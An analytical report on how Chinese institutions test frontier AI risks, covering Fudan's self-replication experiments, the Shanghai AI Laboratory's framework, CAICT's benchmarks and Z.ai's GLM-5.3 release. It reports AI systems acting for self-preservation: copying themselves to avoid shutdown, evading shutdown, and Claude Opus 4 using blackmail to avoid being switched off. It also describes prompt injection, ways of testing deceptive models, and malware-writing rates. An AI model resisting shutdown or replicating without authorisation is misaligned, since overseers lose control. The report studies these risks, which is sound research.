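The basic idea of a framework with thresholds came from abroad. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), such frameworks first emerged in late 2023 with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and an introduction to the concept by the evaluation organisation METR. When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had such policies. They included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company.

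In the introduction to its first report, the laboratory openly draws on documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR to explain what frontier risks are. It takes the distinction between uplift and autonomy from Google. The introduction cites no Chinese law or standard, even though people from the laboratory had helped draft the standard behind the filing system.

The laboratory used American, British and Chinese tools. CyBench comes from American researchers, and the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in a cyberattack that the laboratory used to design its autonomous tests, comes from the American arms company Lockheed Martin. The laboratory ran the hacking puzzles with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and most of the general tests with OpenCompass, a Chinese platform. Two of its cybersecurity quizzes, SecBench and OpsEval, have questions in both Chinese and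 English.

The six stages have a different origin. Engineers and insurers have long identified, analysed, evaluated and treated risks in roughly this order, and Tse and colleagues cite an international standard on risk assessment, IEC/ISO 31010. Five months before the Shanghai framework, the French non-profit SaferAI had already applied the same approach to AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which has a nearly identical title and divides the work into identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The resemblance may reflect borrowing, but two teams starting from the same standards would also have ended up with similar stages.

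Chinese official documents contributed much less. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's framework for its advice that model developers and open-source communities should agree on prohibited uses and tell users about risks. They cite the Global AI Governance Initiative only for its support of developing countries' access to AI. They don't present their zones as a way of carrying out the Initiative's call for a testing system based on risk levels, though the connection was an obvious one to make.

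Some parts do seem to be original to the laboratory or Concordia AI. Western frameworks also consider who might misuse a model and how, but E-T-C requires the tester to specify the environment and the attacker separately for every experiment. The laboratory built its own benchmark for complete attacks because it thought existing tests covered isolated steps and ignored the defenders. It also tests whether groups of agents commit fraud together, which is unusual for a framework of this kind. The most original contribution is probably its attempt to identify, stage by stage, which safeguards stop working once a developer publishes the weights. Most Western developers of the strongest models keep their weights closed, so they have had less reason to do this.

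### Why the laboratory is evidence for several accounts

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, as AI Frontiers notes, and its director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Its tests partly fit the state-channels account, because the Chinese state supports an institution that measures catastrophic risks. But that account also implies that the tests grew out of the existing regulatory system, and the first report contains little evidence of this. The laboratory took its subjects and methods mostly from Western developers and evaluators.

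The safety-community account explains the methods better. Concordia AI helped write the framework, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. That statement's title calls AI safety "a global public good", a phrase the laboratory repeats in its report's introduction. The phrase is too common to be strong evidence of a link, though, and anyone can download CyBench or Inspect without attending a dialogue.

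The companion is better evidence of personal contact. It thanks participants in workshops that Concordia AI co-hosted in Paris and, with the American non-profit FAR.AI, in Shanghai. It also thanks Stephen Casper, an American specialist in open-weight safety and an editor of the 2026 Singapore report, for his suggestions. But this contact took place in 2026, so it can't explain the tests of July 2025.

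The report's apparent audience is evidence for the diplomacy account. The laboratory published the report in English, just before China's main international AI conference, and described its approach as "industry-leading". Zhou Bowen's page at Tsinghua University, which attributes the report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), claims that international AI safety institutions have adopted it but doesn't name any. The laboratory clearly welcomed foreign recognition, but diplomacy is a weak explanation for the report's content. If the main aim was to impress foreigners, the laboratory could have done so without telling them that most Chinese and American models might already be in the yellow zone for biological or chemical risks.

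The laboratory and Concordia AI set the red and yellow lines themselves, and no regulator has required companies to observe them, so a red result would not have obliged DeepSeek or Alibaba to act. The laboratory's influence on these companies depends on whether they choose to listen or whether TC260 writes something similar into a standard.

Z.ai has come closest to accepting the framework, since three of its employees are among the companion's eight contributors. They could draw on the staged release of GLM-5.3, which they had just been through. But the companion consists of recommendations to developers in general. It doesn't include a promise by Z.ai to apply the zones to its next model, or identify which zone GLM-5.3 was in when Z.ai decided to publish the weights.

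## University evaluations and the work they build on

Seven months before the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework, computer scientists at Fudan University reported that two AI systems had crossed a red line by copying themselves. University studies help show where Chinese testing came from, because academics have to cite the work they build on.

### Fudan's self-replication studies

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to an agent program that let it run commands on a computer and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. Then they told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left it to work. A trial succeeded if the system produced a second working copy of itself that would keep running without the first.

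The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five, and neither ever refused. When the computer lacked the usual tools for checking a connection, one system spent about seven rounds writing a replacement. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to clear a software conflict.

Pan and colleagues also tested two scenarios that were more worrying. In one, they added code that told the system to copy itself whenever someone tried to shut it down. In the other, they told the system to pass on the order to replicate to its copy. The system succeeded at least once in each. The team warned that humans could eventually lose control of a growing population of AI systems, and called for international cooperation to prevent this.

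Ten trials can show that a model is able to do something, but they give a poor estimate of how often it succeeds. With five successes in ten, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be between 24% and 76%.

In March 2025 the team repeated the exercise on a larger scale, giving ten trials to each of 32 models with downloadable weights, 15 of them from Chinese developers (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The task was harder this time. The system had to log in to a service, obtain a separate virtual computer and set up its copy there, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. The larger models had two hours and the smaller ones 40 minutes.

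Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once, though elsewhere in the paper the number is nine, perhaps a leftover from an earlier draft. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B did best, each succeeding in seven of ten trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer, succeeded in three. Some of the other 21 may have the ability too, since a model that succeeds once in ten tries on average still has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

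Systems with more capable models copied themselves more often. The correlation between success rate and score on LiveBench, a public test of skills such as coding, mathematics and language, was 0.69, and only systems whose models scored above 39 ever succeeded. This suggests that models gain the ability as they improve in general, without anyone training them for it. A developer could use a cut-off score like this as an early warning and run the full test only on models above it. The cut-off would need regular checking, because a better agent program might let weaker models succeed.

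In the most alarming result, Qwen2.5 72B copied itself to another machine without being instructed to. The researchers had given it a file announcing that its operators would permanently shut it down and install a new version. They asked it to analyse the file and try to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work during the upgrade.

This is weaker evidence of a spontaneous wish to escape than it sounds. The researchers had asked for continued operation, and copying is one way to provide it. The file also named the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade, so the idea was already in the model's input. Pan and colleagues describe this as a single case and give no success rate.

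### Copying is one step of several

The main objection to Fudan's claim is that the researchers had already done the hardest parts. Their instruction in the second study included the login details. The agent's folder held the model's weights and startup scripts, and nobody defended the target machine or tried to find the copy afterwards. Ordinary computer viruses have also copied themselves for decades without permanently escaping human control.

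*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, divides replication in the outside world into four abilities.

| What a model would need | What Fudan's main tests covered |
| --- | --- |
| Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | The weights were already in its folder |
| Set up a working copy on another machine | Covered from start to finish in the second study |
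| Obtain money or computing power | The researchers supplied the login and the machine |
| Keep running while people try to regain control | Absent, apart from separate demonstrations of avoiding a shutdown |

The British testers found that the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of their 20 groups of tasks. But the models could not pass identity checks, and they struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights or to set up lasting copies of themselves. *RepliBench* concluded that the models did "not currently pose a credible threat of self-replication" but were improving rapidly.

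Pan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat acquiring resources as a separate ability from copying, and argue that a model may not need to acquire them itself. People already give agents access to other computers to help manage them, and an agent might come across a password while reading files. A criminal could also start the copying on purpose. These are good reasons to test copying by itself.

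It is a weaker defence of the claim that the systems had crossed a red line. The Beijing red line covers copying "without explicit human approval and assistance". In Fudan's main tests, humans told the system to replicate and gave it a destination for the copy. But Pan and colleagues also quote Stuart Russell, who would forbid any attempt at self-replication, even a failed one, because an attempt indicates unacceptable intent. Under Russell's wording, a system could cross the line just by obeying the instruction.

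Later work has closed part of the gap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that several open-weight models could break into deliberately weak test machines on their own and set up working copies there, in up to a third of attempts. This supports Fudan's warning more than its headline claim, because the result came more than a year later and real networks have better defences.

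### What the team took from abroad

Fudan's test is an adaptation of earlier Western ones, and Pan and colleagues set out the differences themselves in 2025:

| Step | Fudan | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain access | Log in to an imitation cloud service | Google's cloud | Bitcoin wallet | Amazon's cloud |
| Transfer a model | Itself | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-J |
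| Transfer the agent program | Its own | natbot, an open-source web agent | No | Yes |
| Start the agent | Its own | natbot | No | One it builds |
| Answer outside requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Western testers asked a model to install another, smaller model, while Fudan's systems had to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues consider self-copying more dangerous because the copy can make further copies. It may also have been easier in one respect, since the system could find the scripts that started it in its own folder.

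OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models couldn't complete the replication tasks. Pan and colleagues infer that the companies hadn't brought out their models' full abilities, because weaker models succeeded in Fudan's tests. But they didn't test OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini, because those models run on company servers and a copy would stop working if the company switched off the original. A fair comparison would run Fudan's agent program on OpenAI's tasks, or OpenAI's program on Fudan's. Without one, it's impossible to tell whether the companies had missed an ability or Fudan had set an easier task.

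The team's descriptions of its agent program leave the question open. In the 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues call it generic, with no special features for dangerous abilities. On the project's website, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, they credit the result to a "novel capability elicitation technique". A program can be both generic and new, but the more the result depends on a new technique, the weaker the evidence that OpenAI and Google ran their own tests badly.

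The papers' stated reason for the work also came from international sources. Both papers begin with the mathematician John von Neumann and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. To show why replication matters, the second paper quotes the IDAIS statement from Beijing, a ministerial statement from the Seoul summit, METR and Russell. Chinese scientists helped write the IDAIS statement, but none of the four is a Chinese rule or standard.

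The Fudan team's paper is the clearest documented link between the IDAIS red lines and a test in a Chinese laboratory. It quotes the Beijing list and cites its source, whereas TC260's frameworks and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds only resemble the list. The paper's reference list records that the team consulted the statement online on 22 October 2024, 16 days before the date on its published log of a successful trial, 7 November. The team may have started preparing before October, so the dates don't prove that the statement prompted the experiment.

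Researchers can read a statement without having met the people who wrote it. Both papers list Fudan's School of Computer Science as every author's affiliation, and neither has a foreign co-author. Pan Xudong signed an IDAIS statement in July 2025, after both papers had come out, so signing it can't have prompted the tests. He may well have been invited because of them.

The test may also have a domestic source. Yang Min, the senior author of both papers, very probably helped draft TC260-003, which mentioned AI that might "self-replicate" ten months before Fudan's first paper. He may therefore have been thinking about the danger while writing rules for chatbots. But the December paper cites no Chinese rule or standard, and the test's tasks and stated reasons came from outside state channels.

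Academic ambition probably played a part too. The project website presents self-replication as an 80-year-old open problem that "even OpenAI and DeepMind" had failed to solve, and promises benefits for planetary exploration and synthetic biology. This framing is unusual for a warning about a red line. It suggests that some frontier risk testing happens because beating a famous laboratory makes a good paper, an incentive that would exist without any regulator, summit or dialogue.

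### From ability to inclination

Fudan had mostly tested whether a system could copy itself when told to. The next studies tested whether it would do so unprompted. In its July 2025 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory cites Fudan's work and RepliBench as earlier tests of ability and distinguishes its own test from them. The laboratory gave agents ordinary work on a computer cluster like those companies use to run online services, with instructions that never mentioned replication. The testers watched whether an agent decided to copy itself when it faced heavy demand or a shortage of resources.

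*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a similar design. It covers more than 20 agents, tracks their progress through milestones, and combines the measurements into one risk score. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. The study traces the concern about self-replication to OpenAI and the British team behind RepliBench.

It is hard to say how much of this behaviour is dangerous. Starting more copies of a program when too many users arrive is a standard way to run a busy website, and an engineer might do the same. It would be a safety problem if an agent made copies its operators hadn't authorised, or more copies than the job required. A test of inclination therefore depends on where the testers draw that line, while Fudan's test of ability only had to establish whether a copy was running.

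Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on PACEbench, its benchmark for autonomous cyberattacks. According to Concordia AI, the researchers spread the task over several machines, didn't reveal which were vulnerable, and added real defences. The seven models tested solved some simple cases with a single flaw, but did much worse in networks with several machines. None got past the defences, and the researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

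PACEbench also uses Chinese data. In the laboratory's updated report, Liu and colleagues list, beside each known software flaw, the share of human users who had solved it on ichunqiu, a Chinese online platform. These figures roughly indicate how hard each task is. Liu and colleagues also found that models with reasoning abilities were consistently riskier in automated attacks than those without.

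Fudan and PACEbench reached almost opposite conclusions about the models of their day, partly because their tests were set up differently. Fudan removed obstacles and found that many models could do the task, while PACEbench added obstacles and found that none could finish. The first design is useful for earlier warning, and the second for a better estimate of the present danger.

Other groups have worked more on concepts and defences. Peking University led the paper on AI deception, with contributions from Concordia AI's staff. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge worked with about 40 experts from China and abroad to lead the World Internet Conference report, which called for shared testing tools but includes no model tests.

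In early 2026 the spread of the OpenClaw agent gave universities a more immediate problem. Concordia AI lists a security framework from Tsinghua and Ant Group that covers the agent's whole life cycle, and an auditing tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, which Zeng leads. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing University and CAICT found a vulnerability in the agent and published a fix. Large numbers of people in China had started to use OpenClaw, so it would have needed attention even if nobody had drawn up a list of red lines.

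### The older question banks

Tsinghua's SafetyBench belongs to an older line of Chinese benchmarks that deal with content and values. Such a benchmark might ask a model whether an AI should copy itself without permission, then grade the answer, but a model could answer correctly and still copy itself. Fudan instead gave the model a computer and checked whether a second copy was running.

Pan and colleagues pointed to this gap themselves. Neither model in their first study refused to replicate, so they suspected that the developers had not trained the models to refuse. They recommended that developers work on models' behavior as well as what they say. One of the two models was American, so the gap was not limited to companies that had prepared for China's filing system.

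CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign benchmarks overlap in their testing approaches. For question banks, this means a Chinese team can test for a new risk by writing new questions. Tests like Fudan's also require someone to build a realistic computer environment and reset it after every trial.

Concordia AI counted about seven frontier safety papers a month from Chinese institutions in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, though the rate rose little during 2024. Most were about training models to behave as intended or making them harder to trick. Seventeen of the 2024 papers had "agent" in the title. Dangerous capability evaluations were a small part of Chinese safety research, so Fudan's studies are not typical of it.

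In 2024, Chinese researchers published papers on the risks of AI agents in science, the safety of models in chemistry, and how models handle hazardous requests across several sciences. Concordia AI describes all three as strong examples of international collaboration, so foreign researchers took part directly in this work on misuse. The Fudan team adapted Western tests of autonomy without any foreign co-authors, so a count of joint papers would miss the Western influence on its work.

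### Who has used the results

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest user of university work. It built its self-replication test partly in response to Fudan's, and PACEbench became part of its framework. It also develops models, and Fudan included three of its InternLM models among the 32. But the laboratory does its own research and co-authored PACEbench, so its interest doesn't show that commercial companies pay attention to such studies.

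There is less evidence that official bodies have used the university evaluations. In September 2024, before Fudan published anything on the subject, TC260 had already warned that AI might copy itself. CAICT's updated benchmark of February 2026 covers deception and loss of control, but Concordia AI's account of it doesn't mention any university study as a source. TC260's latest framework doesn't name the tests behind its examples of models that resist shutdown. Academics and state testers do cooperate, since CAICT researchers worked with two universities on OpenClaw, but that work concerned an ordinary software flaw.

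The Fudan team makes larger claims about its influence. The team says on its website that it advanced international consensus on self-replication with DeepMind and Anthropic at the Paris summit, and that the British prime minister's AI adviser expressed concern to it. It doesn't point to any policy that changed as a result.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a way to give such findings more weight. They argue that China lacks adequate means of assessing open-source models, and they want a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on methods and standards. At present, a university can test an open model without anyone's permission, but the developer has no duty to respond.

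The foreign developers whose policies inspired Fudan's test have since given self-replication less weight. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from its thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Chinese testers have continued to work on it, and in February 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory added a new self-replication scenario to its tests.

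## Whether government-backed bodies test for catastrophic risk

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, but as a research institute it largely chooses what to study. CAICT sits under a ministry and certifies companies' models, and Concordia AI counts it among China's most prominent government-backed testers of AI safety. If frontier risk testing grew out of existing state testing, we would expect CAICT to have moved from checking what models say to measuring what harm they can do. It has partly done so for cyberattacks, but the results it published between the start of 2025 and April 2026 don't cover loss of control or biological and chemical weapons.

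### The benchmark of 2024

CAICT and AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. According to CAICT's governance report of January 2026, more than 30 organisations helped build it, and it has over a million test items on "bottom lines and red lines", data security and social ethics. Testers combine the items with more than 20 attack methods to see whether they can make a normally well-behaved model give a bad answer.

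CAICT classes the benchmark as a test of content safety and writes that it helps companies stay within the red lines of compliance, which are different from the red lines the IDAIS scientists drew up. It describes testing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability as a separate kind of work, and the examples it gives, the Frontier Model Forum and METR, are both foreign. As late as January 2026, CAICT did not claim that its benchmark was a dangerous capability evaluation.

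The first version went beyond content in places. Ding points out that it included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

TC260's warning about AI that seeks power could have come from the "appeal for power" item in CAICT's benchmark rather than from the Beijing red lines. The benchmark came out five months before TC260's first framework, and the framework's drafters already worked with CAICT. CAICT may have taken the idea from the IDAIS scientists, but it had only a month to do so.

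### Hallucinations first

CAICT's first batch of tests, in 2024, measured how well models resisted attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Its update for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination. All 15 models in the hallucination test invented things more than 10% of the time, and CAICT puts the rate for models that also handle images and other media at over 30%.

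CAICT's position under MIIT largely explains this choice. The ministry wants factories, banks and hospitals to use AI, and a hospital needs to know how often a chatbot makes up a diagnosis but has little use for a test of self-replication. CAICT thanks a savings bank, a coal research institute and two telecoms companies in the governance report, which has a chapter on finance, medicine, transport, energy and communications. It also writes there that global attention has shifted from broad risks to those that hinder industrial use.

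Even when CAICT studied the new reasoning models, it mostly looked for bad content. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to elicit it. Without the starting rate, that could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

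### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT has come closest to frontier risk testing with its July 2025 assessment of 15 open-source models that write code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT published the full results on 24 November in a 58-page report on AI safety, in which it also warned of widespread autonomous cyberattacks.

To build its test set for coding models, CAICT took fragments of code from real open-source projects, turned them into risky requests and applied 13 methods of attack to them. This gave it more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The assessment covered accidental failures, such as faulty code, as well as deliberate misuse, such as writing malware. Concordia AI summarises the results for three kinds of task:

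- **Text to code.** The model writes a program from a description. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- **Code to code.** The model rewrites an existing program. The models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time.
- **Code to text.** The model explains a program. The models made some mistakes, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower.

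Overall, CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

This tells us more than a refusal test would, because CAICT also had to judge whether the code worked. A model that agrees to write malware but can't program would do little to raise the 32.7%. But a model might still score low either because it refused or because it tried and failed, and the difference is crucial for open-weight models like these.

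The 9.5% figure is also ambiguous. If it refers to all outputs, a novice who asks ten times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one ready-made weapon, assuming the attempts are independent. If it refers only to the outputs that worked, the rate per attempt is about 3% and the chance over ten attempts falls to 27%. Both are bad, but the difference could affect a regulator's decision on whether to delay a release.

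None of the three tasks requires a model to carry out an attack on a network it must explore while avoiding defenders, although CAICT had warned about autonomous attacks. The reported figures also include no comparison with what the same non-experts could have done with a search engine. The test set consists of prompts, so "non-experts" probably refers to requests that need no expertise rather than to actual beginners.

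Still, this was a government-backed test of a catastrophic risk, or at least of an early component of one, and it produced unflattering results for three of China's leading developers. It also fits the state-channels account well, because CAICT already had attack prompts, a testing service and a working relationship with the industry. Testing for malware was a natural next step from testing for harmful text.

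### What the anonymous results hide

CAICT published how many models came from each company and how many fell into each risk level, but left most individual results anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the two high-risk models were the most capable of the 15. If they were, risk is increasing with capability and the next generation will probably be worse. If they were small models with poor safety training, the problem is much easier to fix.

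Anonymity also prevents anyone outside CAICT from following a model from one round to the next or checking CAICT's results against other tests. In the same month, July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for named models from Alibaba and DeepSeek on hacking puzzles. If CAICT had named its models, readers could have compared the two lists to see whether the models that wrote malware on request were also the best at breaking into systems.

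One argument for leaving out the names is that CAICT depends on companies to register their models, and a company that expects public embarrassment won't register. That is a good reason when the test is voluntary and the products are unreleased, but a weaker one here, because the 15 models were open-source and CAICT could have downloaded them without asking anybody. CAICT may still have cared more about protecting its relationship with the companies than about warning users, since many of the same companies belong to the alliance it runs.

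CAICT may privately give the names to its ministry or the developers, in which case the test could have led to fixes that outsiders never hear about. The published results don't show whether the test led to any.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control low

In the November 2025 report, CAICT also gave loss of control a "medium-low priority". It ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems are a high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are common but do less damage. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence and the possibility of AI becoming self-aware scored very high on severity but low on likelihood and technological maturity. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

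A testing body with limited staff has good reason to begin with harms that are already happening, but the scoring method is harder to defend. If "maturity" means how far the technology behind a risk has developed, it overlaps heavily with likelihood, since the main reason nobody expects a superhuman system to escape soon is that nobody has built one. The method would then mark loss of control down twice for the same reason.

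The ranking also depends on estimates that CAICT doesn't trust elsewhere. Two months later, CAICT wrote in the governance report that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is difficult to calculate, and that current ways of identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate. CAICT therefore needs more frontier tests to find out whether "unlikely" is still true.

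By January CAICT had also collected evidence that current models sometimes resist control. It cited experiments by the research group Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and safety tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 84% of the time to avoid being switched off. CAICT's industry report from the same month also cites Fudan University's finding that 11 of 32 models could replicate themselves, so at least one official body noticed the university work. But CAICT took the finding from a news page and wrote that two of the models had shown they could "actively" generate copies in an open environment, although Fudan's researchers had told them to do it.

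None of these results came from CAICT's own tests. They also don't directly contradict its ranking, because CAICT was ranking a future danger from much more capable systems. A model misbehaving in a contrived experiment is at most an early sign of that danger.

The November report from CAICT, the central government's best-known AI tester, also did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This surprised Concordia AI, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. Three days after the report came out, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

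### Version 2.0 and its frontier tests

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which has a new category for frontier safety. CAICT was likely designing the category at about the time it ranked loss of control low in November, because its January report already includes the new framework and dates the update to 2025. The new category therefore probably doesn't reflect a quick change of mind. Adding a risk to a framework without testing for it straight away is one way to carry out "long-term monitoring and technical preparation".

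The frontier category has four parts. The table compares them with what CAICT published from the start of 2025 to April 2026.

| Part of the frontier category | CAICT's published results | Evidence CAICT cited from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | None | AI agents conversing in a non-human language |
| Deception | None | Tests of Claude Opus 4 |
| Loss of control | None | Palisade's shutdown tests; Fudan's replication tests |
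| Misuse in dangerous domains | Cyber misuse only, in the coding test that preceded version 2.0 | None comparable for biology or chemistry |

The first results under version 2.0, for the first quarter of 2026, covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, a phone assistant that declines to write an insult may still delete the user's files if a stranger's email contains an instruction to do so. This is roughly what one would expect, since the industry has spent years preparing for the filing system's content tests.

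CAICT then invited companies to register for a round of tests in June and July. The tests Ding picked out included the safety of coding models, the trustworthiness of development platforms, the safety of AI smartphones, and how autonomously AI writes code. The last test could help show whether models are starting to automate AI research, depending on how CAICT designed it. In April, Concordia AI noted that it was unclear when CAICT would get to the rest of the new benchmark.

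CAICT already tracks what models can do through a benchmark called FactTesting, now in its third version. The latest results suggest that planning and decision-making are improving quickly from a low base, while learning without supervision remains a weak point. A model would need these abilities before loss of control became a practical worry. CAICT could therefore use the scores as an early warning and run the frontier tests on any model that scores above a certain level, but in the published material the two benchmarks are separate projects.

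If CAICT starts testing models for deception, it will probably use methods developed largely in the West. Its section on testing for autonomy recommends three. Evaluators can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, a method CAICT credits to Anthropic and academic partners. They can disguise a test as an ordinary task to bring out abilities the model is hiding, which CAICT credits to the British evaluators Apollo Research. They can also read the model's chain of reasoning as well as its answers, which CAICT credits to OpenAI and LASR Labs.

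A domestic standard could make such tests more than a service to willing companies. CAICT's industry report lists a standard on methods for benchmarking the safety of large models among the priorities of MIIT's AI standards committee, though it was only a proposal at the time. The standard could include the frontier category or cover only content, data and ethics, like the 2024 version.

### How the state responded to OpenClaw

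When the OpenClaw agent spread through China in early 2026, state bodies showed that they can act quickly on a risk they consider urgent. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cyber emergency response team, warned of hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plugins and agents that misunderstand what their users want. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which became popular on social media. AIIA collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests.

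Almost all of this was about keeping attackers from hijacking an agent. CNCERT's warning that agents can misunderstand users comes closest to loss of control, but it was not a test. AIIA's tests covered the security of the cloud services that host the agent, so they don't show whether a capable agent would break out of its limits with no attacker involved.

On catastrophic risk, China still relies mainly on the people who build the models. Zhang Linghan, who helped draft the standard behind the filing system, has said that the country's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, she said the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

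## What developers tested after signing, and the view that pledges changed little

Zhang Linghan says China's rules for frontier AI depend mainly on how developers choose to behave. If so, the developers' record should show whether their pledges mattered. Sceptics think the pledges mattered very little. In their view, companies signed, published almost nothing, and began to hold models back only when the models became good enough at hacking to cause trouble, or when governments and rivals were watching.

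Zhipu is the natural company to start with, because it was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

### What Zhipu owed

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was supposed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on public evidence and their survey answers, found no published framework from the company by 3 June 2026. The institute had also found none when it compared developers' policies in late 2025.

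Z.ai has been more open in other ways. It answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Its staff also helped Concordia AI write a November 2026 guide to open-weight risk, which is the closest thing to the document Z.ai pledged, but Z.ai has not promised to follow it.

The French company Mistral also signed in Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute found no framework from it either, so this failure is not limited to China. Nobody in either country had the power to enforce the promise.

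### What Z.ai found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the announcement's title included the phrase "Emergent Cyber Capabilities". In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training.

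The card reports three hacking benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is included here for comparison:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in real software (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym | Turn flaws into working attacks (869 tasks, longer time limit) | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 293 tasks |
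| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible in attacking hardened software (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3's CyberGym score drew attention because it beat the American models, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 83.8%, means little because it amounts to about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run. The other two results matter more for frontier risk because a working attack is mainly useful to an attacker (or to someone testing defences), while defenders also need to find flaws. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor, but fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

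GLM-5.3's cyber ability was only partly "emergent". Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much it also improved at exploiting them. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that a Zhipu co-founder had already told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. The company may not have expected the ability to exploit vulnerabilities so soon, but it very likely welcomed it.

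### The two-week hold

Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. During that time, according to Axios, an access programme let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that ordinary customers could also use the model from the start, through Z.ai's coding products and API. The delay therefore applied only to downloads, the one form of access Z.ai can't later withdraw.

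Little is public about the evaluation. Z.ai's model card doesn't name the partners, describe their tests, report what they found or specify what result would have delayed the release of the weights further. Z.ai had announced the timing beforehand, and noze quotes it as saying, "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". The company could have missed that date if its partners had found something alarming, but setting a date in advance suggests that Z.ai expected to release the weights whatever the tests showed.

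*GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights at the end of August, after what the company said were about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. It is hard to tell what the hardening changed, because the *GLM-5.3* card gives the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores as the launch announcement. Either the hardening didn't affect the model's hacking ability, or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests on the version it released. The hardening may have focused on refusals, which users of an open-weight model can remove.

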